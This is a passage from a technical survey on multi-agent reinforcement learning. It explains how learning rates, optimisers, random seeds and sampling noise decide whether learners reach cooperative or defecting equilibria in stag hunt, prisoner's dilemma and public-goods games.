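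A shared learning rate can also affect the outcome even when updates do not overshoot. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory. Players estimate the value of each action while all policies stay fixed. Each player then updates the values that guide its choices, moving them a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new estimates, and usually picks the action with the higher value.

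For some discount factors and exploration rates, grim trigger and always defecting are both equilibria at any learning rate $\alpha$, but lowering $\alpha$ changes how often the players reach each one. Martucci and colleagues show that, in the limit of very small $\alpha$, the relative sizes of the value differences between actions shape the basins of attraction. Depending on those sizes, lowering $\alpha$ can favour either grim trigger or defection. Their players learn values instead of following policy gradients, so the direction of the effect may not carry over to PPO.

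### When one player learns faster

In the stag hunt where player 1 starts with a 90% probability of hunting stag and player 2 with 65%, small steps move player 1 towards hare and player 2 towards stag. If player 2's probability rises above 75% before player 1's falls below it, both end up hunting stag. If player 1's falls below 75% first, both end up hunting hare.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the two probabilities of hunting stag, $u_1$ and $u_2$ the corresponding logit gaps, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ the learning rates. Very small natural-gradient steps follow

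$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = \eta_1(4q-3), \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt} = \eta_2(4p-3).$$

Define $g(u) = 4\ln(1+e^u) - 3u$. Its derivative is four times the probability of stag minus 3, so $g(u_1)/\eta_1$ and $g(u_2)/\eta_2$ both change at the rate $(4p-3)(4q-3)$. Their difference,

$$\frac{g(u_1)}{\eta_1} - \frac{g(u_2)}{\eta_2},$$

therefore stays constant throughout learning.

The function $g$ has its minimum, about 2.249, at the 75% threshold. At the start it is 2.619 for player 1 and 2.342 for player 2, which puts them 0.369 and 0.093 above the minimum. If we subtract the minimum from both values of $g$, the difference between the two terms is still constant. If player 1 reaches 75% first, its term is then zero while player 2's is positive, so the difference is negative. It must have been negative at the start too:

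$$\frac{0.369}{\eta_1} < \frac{0.093}{\eta_2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{\eta_1}{\eta_2} > 3.98.$$

With equal learning rates, the players end up hunting stag. If player 1 learns more than about four times as fast as player 2, both end up hunting hare. Ordinary-sized steps give the same result. If both rates are 0.1, player 2's probability of hunting stag passes 75% after nine updates, while player 1's is still 88%. If player 1's rate is 0.5 instead, player 1's probability falls below 75% after nine updates, while player 2's is only 71%.

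Unequal rates can also help players reach the stag equilibrium. If one player starts with a 50% chance of hunting stag and the other with 85%, equal rates lead both to hunt hare, but they end up hunting stag if the first learns more than about 3.9 times as fast as the second. If we draw both starting probabilities uniformly at random, about 16% of pairs end up hunting stag with equal rates. That share approaches 25% as one player becomes much faster than the other, because the fast player adapts to its partner almost at once and the outcome depends only on whether the slow player starts above 75%.

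The critical ratio depends on the learning rule as well as the game. For starting probabilities of 90% and 65%, small steps give:

| Rule | Player 1's rate must exceed player 2's by a factor of | 
|---|---|
| Adam with exact gradients | 2.3 |
| Natural gradient | 4.0 |
| Ordinary softmax gradient | 7.3 |

Player 1 learns more slowly under the ordinary gradient because its policy is closer to deterministic, so it needs a larger learning rate to reach the threshold before player 2. Adam moves both logits at a speed set by the learning rate alone, so the ratio of learning rates needed depends only on each logit's distance from the threshold. With a ratio of 3, natural-gradient players would hunt stag and Adam players would hunt hare. A ratio measured under one learning rule therefore doesn't predict what PPO will do with a different optimiser.

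If two natural-gradient hunters both start with less than a 75% chance of hunting stag, both move towards hare at every update, whatever their learning rates. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a game with equilibria worth 4 and 3. Independent learners who never stop exploring select the equilibrium worth 3 because it is more robust to a partner's mistakes, and a better learning rate doesn't change this.

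A related conserved quantity appears in congestion games. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) studies two large groups of drivers who share the same two routes but learn at different rates. Both groups face the same costs, so their logits move in a fixed proportion, even when the steps are large. Their average behaviour over time approaches the equilibrium even if their current policies don't settle.

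### Warped basins in other games

Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, found the same dependence on relative learning speed in games where players choose real numbers. In one game, two players each pick a point on a circle, and each wants to be near its own favourite location but far from the other player. The game has two stable equilibria, at angles of (−1.063, 1.014) and (1.408, −0.325) radians.

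The experiments used a fast learning rate of 0.171 and a slow one of 0.017. When both players had the same rate, whether fast or slow, paths from $(\pi/3, \pi/3)$ and $(-\pi/3, -\pi/3)$ both led to the first equilibrium. Unequal rates changed the shapes of the two basins of attraction, so the same starting points could lead to different equilibria.

Chasnov and colleagues observed that the faster player tends to reach its best reply and then follow it as the slower player moves. They compare the slower player to a leader and suggest that it has an advantage. In this game, however, the slower player can do worse. If both players start at $\pi/3$ and player 2 is faster, player 2 quickly moves toward the second equilibrium and player 1 adapts. Player 1's cost there is −0.32, compared with −0.97 at the first equilibrium (lower is better). Player 2 also does worse, with a cost of −1.29 instead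 of −1.70.

In the other example, four agents must cross a circle without colliding while using little fuel. Each starts with the path that would be best if the others weren't there. The final paths depended on which agent's learning was slowed. An agent that learns slowly stays closer to its original path, so the others have to adjust more.

### Which equilibria stay stable at any ratio

Changing the learning rates can reshape a basin without making its equilibrium unstable. For games in which two players each choose a single real number, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* that a Nash equilibrium that is stable at one ratio of learning rates is stable at every ratio. They assumed that each player's payoff curves strictly downwards in its own choice at the equilibrium, and that the steps are very small.

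The proof is short. Let $a_{ij}$ be the rate at which player $i$'s gradient changes with player $j$'s choice, and let $\tau$ here be player 2's learning rate divided by player 1's. Small deviations die out if

$$a_{11} + \tau a_{22} < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tau\,(a_{11}a_{22} - a_{12}a_{21}) > 0.$$

At such an equilibrium $a_{11}$ and $a_{22}$ are both negative, so the first condition always holds. The sign of the second expression doesn't depend on $\tau$.

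Any stable point that isn't an equilibrium becomes unstable at some ratio of the players' learning rates. The quadratic game of Mazumdar and colleagues has such a point at zero, where player 2 makes its worst possible choice. There $a_{11} = -2$ and $a_{22} = 1$, so the point attracts the players only while $\tau$, player 2's learning rate divided by player 1's, is below 2. Above 2, they move away from it.

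If players choose several numbers at once, as when training neural networks, changing the ratio of their learning rates can destabilise a Nash equilibrium. In a companion paper with the same title, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) proved that this can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, again assuming strict downward curvature. They give a similar guarantee for potential games.

Matching pennies doesn't satisfy the curvature assumption, because each player's payoff is linear in its own probability. Unequal learning rates stretch the players' orbits in the direction of the faster player but don't make them converge. In the stag hunt, both pure equilibria attract nearby natural-gradient players at any ratio of learning rates, and the mixed equilibrium remains a saddle point. The ratio changes only the boundary between their basins of attraction.

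### A population with varied learning rates

With many players, the spread of learning rates can determine whether anyone cooperates. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs a player $c = 0.5$ and gives its co-player $b = 1$. A player's policy consists of the probability $p_C$ of cooperating after the co-player cooperated and the probability $p_D$ of cooperating after it defected. Wolfe and Plotkin call $p_D$ forgiveness. Both probabilities stay between 0.001 and 0.999, so players occasionally depart from any rule.

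A player's degree of reciprocity is $r = p_C - p_D$. Against a co-player with reciprocity $r$, a player loses $c$ from each extra act of cooperation and gains $br$ on average, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if $r$ exceeds the threshold $c/b$, which is one half here.

The players start with policies drawn uniformly at random. At each step, every player computes the exact gradient of its average payoff against the whole population, and all players update at once. They use plain projected gradient ascent on the two probabilities, without a softmax. Every player has a learning rate of 0.2 in one condition, while in the other the rates are spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, which keeps the average at 0.2.

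| | Uniform rates | Varied rates |
|---|---|---|
| Final behaviour | Always defect | Close to generous tit-for-tat |
| Average payoff per round | Close to 0 | Close to 0.5 |
| Recovery after random disturbances to generous tit-for-tat | In none of 500 runs | In all 500 runs |

Generous tit-for-tat almost always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it cooperates after about half of all defections. Players with varied learning rates earn close to the most a population could earn per round, which is about 0.5.

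### Why the slow learners matter

In both populations, the initial policies show no reciprocity on average, so every player's gradient at first points towards lower $p_C$ and lower $p_D$. Fast learners soon defect almost all the time, which changes the gradient for players whose $p_C$ and $p_D$ are still falling. Against a population of defectors, a player almost never has to respond to cooperation, so $p_C$ hardly affects its payoff. With the limits used in the simulation, $p_D$ then falls 999 times as fast as $p_C$.

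Slow learners that started with a high $p_C$ have changed little by the time this happens. They then stop forgiving defection but still return cooperation, which leaves them close to tit-for-tat. When everyone learns at the same rate, every player's $p_C$ falls during the early decline, and none keeps such a high value.

Every player soon has minimal forgiveness, and the distribution of $p_C$ at that point largely determines the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by changing the learning rates then. The population that had started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after they gave everyone the same, sufficiently low rate. The population that had started with a uniform rate still ended in defection after they varied its rates. Variation in learning rates therefore matters because of the values of $p_C$ it preserves early in learning.

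The average $p_C$ isn't what saves cooperation. It was higher in the population with uniform rates, but the highest individual values were lower. A few strong reciprocators can matter because the gradient between two players contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{(1-r_1r_2)^2}.$$

This is about 1.8 if both players have a reciprocity of 0.5, and about 28 if both have 0.9. Between two strong reciprocators, one act of cooperation prompts a long series of cooperative replies, so each has much more to gain from cooperating. As they become more reciprocal, they also give the remaining players a reason to cooperate.

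Wolfe and Plotkin proved that an unforgiving population must move to defection under one condition on its distribution of reciprocity, and to tit-for-tat under another if forgiveness stays fixed at its minimum. Neither simulated population met either condition when it first became unforgiving. The population with uniform learning rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900. The evidence that varied learning rates lead all the way to generous tit-for-tat comes from simulation.

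Once reciprocity is high enough, forgiveness starts to raise an agent's own payoff, because it restores cooperation after an accidental defection. Forgiveness then rises until reciprocity has fallen back to $c/b$. At that point a co-player gets the same payoff whatever it does, so all gradients are zero.

If every player at this resting point becomes even slightly more forgiving, reciprocity falls below $c/b$ and cooperating no longer increases a player's payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that the population can't return from such a shift when all players learn at a rate of 0.2. When learning rates vary, the population also moves away at first, but the slow learners again retain enough reciprocity to bring it back.

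Population size also matters. Across 25 starting populations for each setting, groups of ten often had mixed outcomes, while groups of 1,000 nearly all cooperated or nearly all defected. More varied learning rates allowed cooperation at lower benefit-to-cost ratios, but at some ratios no amount of variation was enough. Even with uniform rates, adding small random changes to each update led a large population to a similar cooperative outcome. But among 1,000 isolated pairs with noisy updates, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation.

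### Would natural gradient or PPO preserve cooperation?

Wolfe and Plotkin tested neither rule, and natural policy gradient would remove an important part of their mechanism. Against defectors, slow learners keep a high $p_C$ because they rarely need to respond to cooperation, so the ordinary gradient on $p_C$ is tiny. The natural gradient cancels the effect of how often each situation occurs, so it would lower the logits for $p_C$ and $p_D$ at the same speed. Slow learners would still take longer to defect, but their probability of returning cooperation would keep falling, and the population might not recover.

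PPO begins each batch with an ordinary policy-gradient step, so it could preserve more of this reciprocity. If no co-player cooperates during a batch, a player with a separate logit for each situation receives no data that would change $p_C$. But Adam can enlarge small gradients, which would weaken this protection of $p_C$. A neural network could lose the protection even without Adam, because the same weights affect both probabilities, so learning not to forgive defection could also make the player less likely to return cooperation.

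## How random seeds change the equilibrium reached

Two training runs with the same payoffs, learning rule and learning rates can reach different equilibria if their random seeds differ. The seed sets the starting point of the program's random number generator. Running the same code twice with one seed normally gives the same run, while a new seed changes the random draws made during training. The seed hardly matters in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where almost every path leads to defection. In the stag hunt, it can determine which side of a basin boundary the players end up on, and therefore which equilibrium they reach.

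### What a seed fixes

*An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) lists random exploration, noise in the environment and stochastic gradient updates among the reasons training runs are hard to compare. A seed also fixes a neural network's initial weights.

The random seed sets the initial weights, which determine the starting policies. Suppose each agent's initial logit gap between stag and hare in a stag hunt is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. With small natural-gradient steps and equal learning rates, about 5% of pairs end up hunting stag if the standard deviation is 1, but only about 0.1% do if it is 0.5. Networks whose initial outputs are close to zero therefore start in the basin of attraction of the hare equilibrium with almost every seed.

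Reward randomisation, a method from 2021, deals with this by varying the payoffs as well as the seed. The players train in several copies of the game with randomly altered payoffs, then take the most successful policies back to the original game. For example, if the payoff for hare is 1 instead of 3, stag is better whenever the partner hunts it more than 25% of the time, so players who start at even odds of hunting stag or hare learn to hunt stag. Once both hunt stag well over 75% of the time, hare's payoff can return to 3 and they will keep hunting stag. If we draw hare's payoff uniformly between 0 and 4, half of the draws lead players who start at even odds to hunt stag.

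Randomness in sampled actions matters most when the agents' policies are near the boundary between those that lead to one equilibrium and those that lead to another. For example, if two hunters each hunt stag 76% of the time, stag earns 3.04 on average and hare earns 3. Over 100 rounds in which one hunter chooses stag, there is a 36% chance that its partner joins in fewer than 75, which makes hare look better even though stag is the better action. Over 1,000 such rounds, the chance of hare looking better is still 22%. If updates based on such samples lower both hunters' probability of choosing stag below 75%, the exact gradient also points towards hare.

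Unlike matrix games, grid worlds have many random events in the environment. In the Coin Game, the random positions of the coins determine how often an agent can easily reach one that belongs to the other agent, and so how soon it learns to take such coins.

The order of the data also matters, because a PPO update on one minibatch can push an action's probability past the clipping limit before the player has used the other minibatches. The same samples in a different order can therefore produce a slightly different policy, which is enough to change the outcome if the players are very close to a boundary.

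### The learning rate and the strength of the noise

A sampled update is the learning rate $\eta$ times a noisy estimate of the gradient. Let the estimate have mean $m$ and variance $v$, and suppose that both stay roughly constant over $T$ independent updates. The total change in the parameter then has

$$\text{mean } \eta T m, \qquad \text{variance } \eta^2 T v.$$

The expected movement from each update, or drift, is proportional to the learning rate, while the variance is proportional to its square. If we cut the learning rate to a tenth and train for ten times as many updates, the total drift is the same but the total variance is only a tenth as large.

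For example, suppose two hunters each hunt stag 80% of the time. They update after every round using the ordinary policy gradient, with their average payoff of 3.16 as the baseline. The table shows how one hunter's logit gap changes over the same total amount of learning.

| Learning rate | Updates | Expected change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | +0.064 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 100 | +0.064 | 0.058 |
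| 0.001 | 1,000 | +0.064 | 0.018 |

The hunter drops below the 75% threshold if its gap falls by 0.29. At a learning rate of 0.1, hunting stag alone in four of the ten rounds is enough, and the chance of at least four such rounds is about 6%. At a rate of 0.01, the hunter would have to hunt stag alone in nearly 40 of 100 rounds, which almost never happens because the expected number is 16.

Averaging each update over a batch of $B$ rounds divides its variance by $B$. For a fixed amount of learning, the noise therefore depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so doubling the batch reduces it as much as halving the rate. Changing only the learning rate changes the noise as well as the speed of learning.

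Noise matters less once the players are close to an attracting equilibrium. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, proved that policies starting near an equilibrium converge to it with high probability if the step sizes are suitable and the equilibrium satisfies a second-order condition like those used to identify a maximum in optimisation. This holds even when REINFORCE estimates the gradients from play. The squared distance to the equilibrium falls at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ updates. But the result is local, so it doesn't determine which equilibrium a run will approach from a distant start.

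Researchers can follow the whole learning path by replacing the random updates with a diffusion, a continuous random motion with the same mean and variance. *The Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Softmax Policy Gradient in Games* (Leung, Hu and Leung, 2024) uses this approach to analyse the random effects of exploration. It shows stochastic stability under self-play, meaning roughly that learning tends to stay near an equilibrium despite the noise. A 2026 study uses the same approach for a population in which noise helps cooperation to start.

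### Cooperation through partner selection

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always pays $c$ more than cooperating:

| Agent's action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $b$ | 0 |
| Defect | $b + c$ | $c$ |

They set $b = 3$ and $c = 0.1$, so the temptation to defect is small. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which doesn't depend on earlier rounds. In every episode, one randomly chosen agent plays $H$ rounds against partners from the population, then updates its policy by REINFORCE with no baseline and no discounting. A fixed rule determines whether the agent keeps its partner after each round. Russell and colleagues compared four:

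- **Out-for-tat:** the pair stays together only if both cooperated.
- **Reverse out-for-tat:** the pair stays together only if both defected.
- **Always stay:** the agent keeps its partner for the whole episode.
- **Always switch:** the agent draws a new partner after every round.

Neither always staying nor always switching gives an agent a reason to cooperate. With always staying, this is because its partner doesn't react to what it does. Russell and colleagues proved that the average dynamics lead to defection under both rules.

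Out-for-tat rewards cooperation by letting agents keep good partners. Let $Y$ be the first partner's probability of cooperating, with mean $\mu$ across the population. An agent that cooperates keeps this partner with probability $Y$ and otherwise draws a new one, so its next partner cooperates with average probability

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \cdot Y + (1-Y)\mu\right] = \mu + \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

An agent that defects always draws a new partner, who cooperates with average probability $\mu$. In a two-round episode, cooperating in the first round therefore gains $b\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ in the second. Cooperating costs $c$ in each of the two rounds, so the total advantage of cooperation is

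$$\Delta G = b\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2c.$$

If every agent has the same policy, the variance is zero and an agent cannot benefit from cooperating, since no partner is better than another. Reverse out-for-tat gives the same formula. It keeps defectors together, so an agent that defects tends to end up with a worse partner.

With $b = 3$ and $c = 0.1$, the variance must exceed 0.067. Probabilities between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4, so with two rounds cooperation can be worthwhile only if $b > 8c$. Russell and colleagues give the looser condition $b > 4c$. Longer episodes make cooperation easier to sustain, because an agent can keep a good partner for more rounds. Their proof implies that a variance above 0.037 is enough for ten rounds.

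If the starting variance is high enough, the average dynamics move the population towards cooperation, but it never becomes fully cooperative. As more agents cooperate almost always, the variance falls, and learning stops when $b\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) = 2c$.

### When noise supplies the variance

The average dynamics leave out sampling noise, so Russell and colleagues also derived a diffusion. For an agent that cooperates with probability $x$ and has learning rate $\alpha$, it is

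$$dx = \left[2\alpha x^2(1-x)^2\,\Delta G + 2x(1-x)(1-2x)\,\Sigma\right]dt + 2x(1-x)\sqrt{\Sigma}\,dW.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the variance of one update to the logit for cooperating, and $W$ is a Wiener process, a continuous path whose steps are independent and normally distributed. The term with $\Delta G$ is the drift from the payoffs and is proportional to $\alpha$. The other term in the brackets comes from the softmax's curvature and pulls the average of $x$ towards one half. Both this term and the variance added by the last term are proportional to $\alpha^2$. The noise in $x$ vanishes at 0 and 1, so agents near either extreme change slowly and tend to accumulate there.

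We can estimate the size of these effects when every agent cooperates half the time. At a learning rate of 0.01, one two-round episode changes an agent's logit gap by −0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.043. After each agent has played 100 episodes, the average drift is about −0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 across agents. At a rate of 0.001, the same drift takes 1,000 episodes, and the standard deviation is only about 0.14. The higher rate therefore spreads the agents apart before they have, on average, drifted far towards defection.

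To check the diffusion, Russell and colleagues ran 30 simulations of 1,000 agents over 5 million episodes and averaged the resulting distributions. The averages closely matched the numerical solution for all four rules. Defection became dominant under the always-stay and always-switch rules. Under the other two, one cluster of agents learned to defect and another to cooperate.

The agents' starting probabilities in those simulations came from a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is broad and centred on one half. Its variance is 0.05, below the 0.067 required for two-round episodes, so the agents initially drifted towards defection on average. Sampling noise presumably provided much of the missing variance.

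A second experiment tested this more directly by starting every agent at exactly 50% cooperation under out-for-tat. Russell and colleagues compared learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 and trained ten times longer at the lower rate. The higher rate created more variance, from which a cooperating cluster grew. They add that their diffusion becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises.

Russell and colleagues proved that, if the population already has enough variance, average cooperation rises at first when the learning rate is low enough, so a high rate isn't always better for cooperation. The proof doesn't guarantee that the cooperation lasts. They also proved that the diffusion has at least one stationary distribution, which may have all its weight at pure defection and pure cooperation.

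PPO might produce less of this useful noise because it subtracts a critic's estimate from the returns. In the example above, subtracting the average return would cut the variance of an update by almost two thirds. Larger batches would cut it further. The study did not include PPO or natural policy gradient, so it is unclear whether a cooperating cluster would still form under either method.

### Counting outcomes instead of averaging rewards

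If 20% of training runs in the stag hunt end at stag and the rest at hare, the average reward is 3.2, although no run earns 3.2. Running more seeds only narrows the confidence interval around that average. An experimenter who sees only the average might think that each run reached partial cooperation. Plotting the final reward of every run, or counting how many runs reach each outcome, avoids this mistake. In the grid worlds, a wide interval such as the 248 ± 198 for plain PPO in Clean Up could be a sign of such a split.

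An experiment with few seeds can also miss an outcome entirely. If each run reaches that outcome with probability $f$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-f)^n$.

| Seeds | Chance of missing an outcome with a frequency of 20% | 95% upper limit on the frequency of an outcome that no run shows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 8 | 17% | 31% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 14% |
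| 50 | 0.001% | 6% |

The grid-world studies commonly use five or eight seeds. If all five runs end in defection, almost half of all seeds could still lead to cooperation. To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, a study needs 14 seeds if the outcome occurs in 20% of runs, and 59 if it occurs in 5%.

Only separate runs count towards these totals. Two hunters in one run influence each other and usually end up at the same equilibrium, so they count as one observation. Evaluating a trained policy over 1,000 more episodes measures its reward more precisely but doesn't show what other seeds would have learned.

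### Mapping outcomes across learning rates and seeds

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, tested many learning rates and ran enough seeds to count outcomes. In their game, 448 cooperators, who produce a shared resource, and 192 defectors, who only consume it, live on a ring of 64 patches. These types are fixed, and the agents learn only whether to stay, move left or move right. They earn more where there is more resource and less where it is crowded. Each agent learns from its own reward by Q-learning, with its own table of action values.

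Zhang and Zhao tried 15 learning rates for each type, from 0.00625 to 0.8, which gives 225 combinations. They trained each combination with ten seeds, or 20 when the defectors' learning rate was 0.05. After 200 episodes, they froze the policies to prevent further learning and tested them from a starting arrangement that hadn't appeared in training.

In part of the map, the agents formed bands that travelled around the ring. With the defectors' rate at 0.05, a fairly small increase in the cooperators' rate changed this from an outcome that no seed produced to one that nearly every seed produced:

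| Cooperators' learning rate | Runs with travelling bands, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.079 | 0 |
| 0.089 | 2 |
| 0.100 | 8 |
| 0.112 | 16 |
| 0.126 | 19 |

At a rate of 0.1, the seed largely determines whether bands travel. If 10% of seeds produce traveling bands at a rate of 0.089, an experiment with five seeds would show none 59% of the time.

The seed also determines which way the travelling bands move. Agents begin with no preference, because the environment treats left and right alike and all the entries in an agent's table start out equal, but most agents in a run with travelling bands came to favour the same direction. At learning rates of 0.2 for cooperators and 0.05 for defectors, all ten runs produced travelling bands, six in one direction and four in the other. The bands' average speed was about 1.06 patches per unit of time, but their average velocity was only 0.12 because opposite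 directions largely cancelled out, so the average velocity alone would make the bands appear almost stationary.

To test whether the shared preference caused the movement, Zhang and Zhao averaged each agent's policy with its mirror image. At the same learning rates, this reduced the number of test runs with travelling bands from 49 out of 50 to none.

Runs with the same seed have the same starting arrangements and decision timing at every learning rate, which makes comparisons between rates more precise. But once the policies differ, the program uses the remaining random numbers differently, so exploratory moves and tie-breaks differ.

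Training time mattered as much as the learning rates. The next table shows how many runs out of ten had travelling bands after different amounts of training.

| Cooperators' / defectors' rate | 50 episodes | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141 / 0.05 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.025 / 0.0125 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 |

With the first pair of rates, every run had travelling bands after 200 episodes, but almost none did after 800. Five longer runs at rates of 0.2 and 0.05 kept gaining and losing the bands. From episode 200 to 1,600, each run had travelling bands at 21 to 26 of its 71 checkpoints, and the bands reversed direction three to six times.

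The effect on the agents' total payoff was more consistent. In every combination in the map, total payoff was lower on average than if all the agents had moved at random, because learning made them crowd together. It was also lower at all 1,600 checkpoints in the experiment on training length. But the order of the learning conditions changed. After 200 episodes, total payoff was higher when both types learned at a rate of 0.05 (1,977) than when only cooperators learned (1,759). Late in the longer runs, with three seeds per condition, it was lower when both types learned (1,587 against 1,731).

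The same experiment roughly tests whether only the ratio of the rates and the total amount of learning matter. If so, dividing both rates by four and training four times as long would leave the outcome about the same. Four of ten runs had travelling bands after 200 episodes with rates of 0.1 and 0.05, but nine of ten had them after 800 episodes with rates of 0.025 and 0.0125. At a slightly lower ratio, the same change raised the count from zero to seven. Weaker sampling noise at the lower rates could explain the difference. Exploration could also explain it, because it reached its minimum after 160 episodes in both cases and so stayed low for a much larger part of the longer runs.
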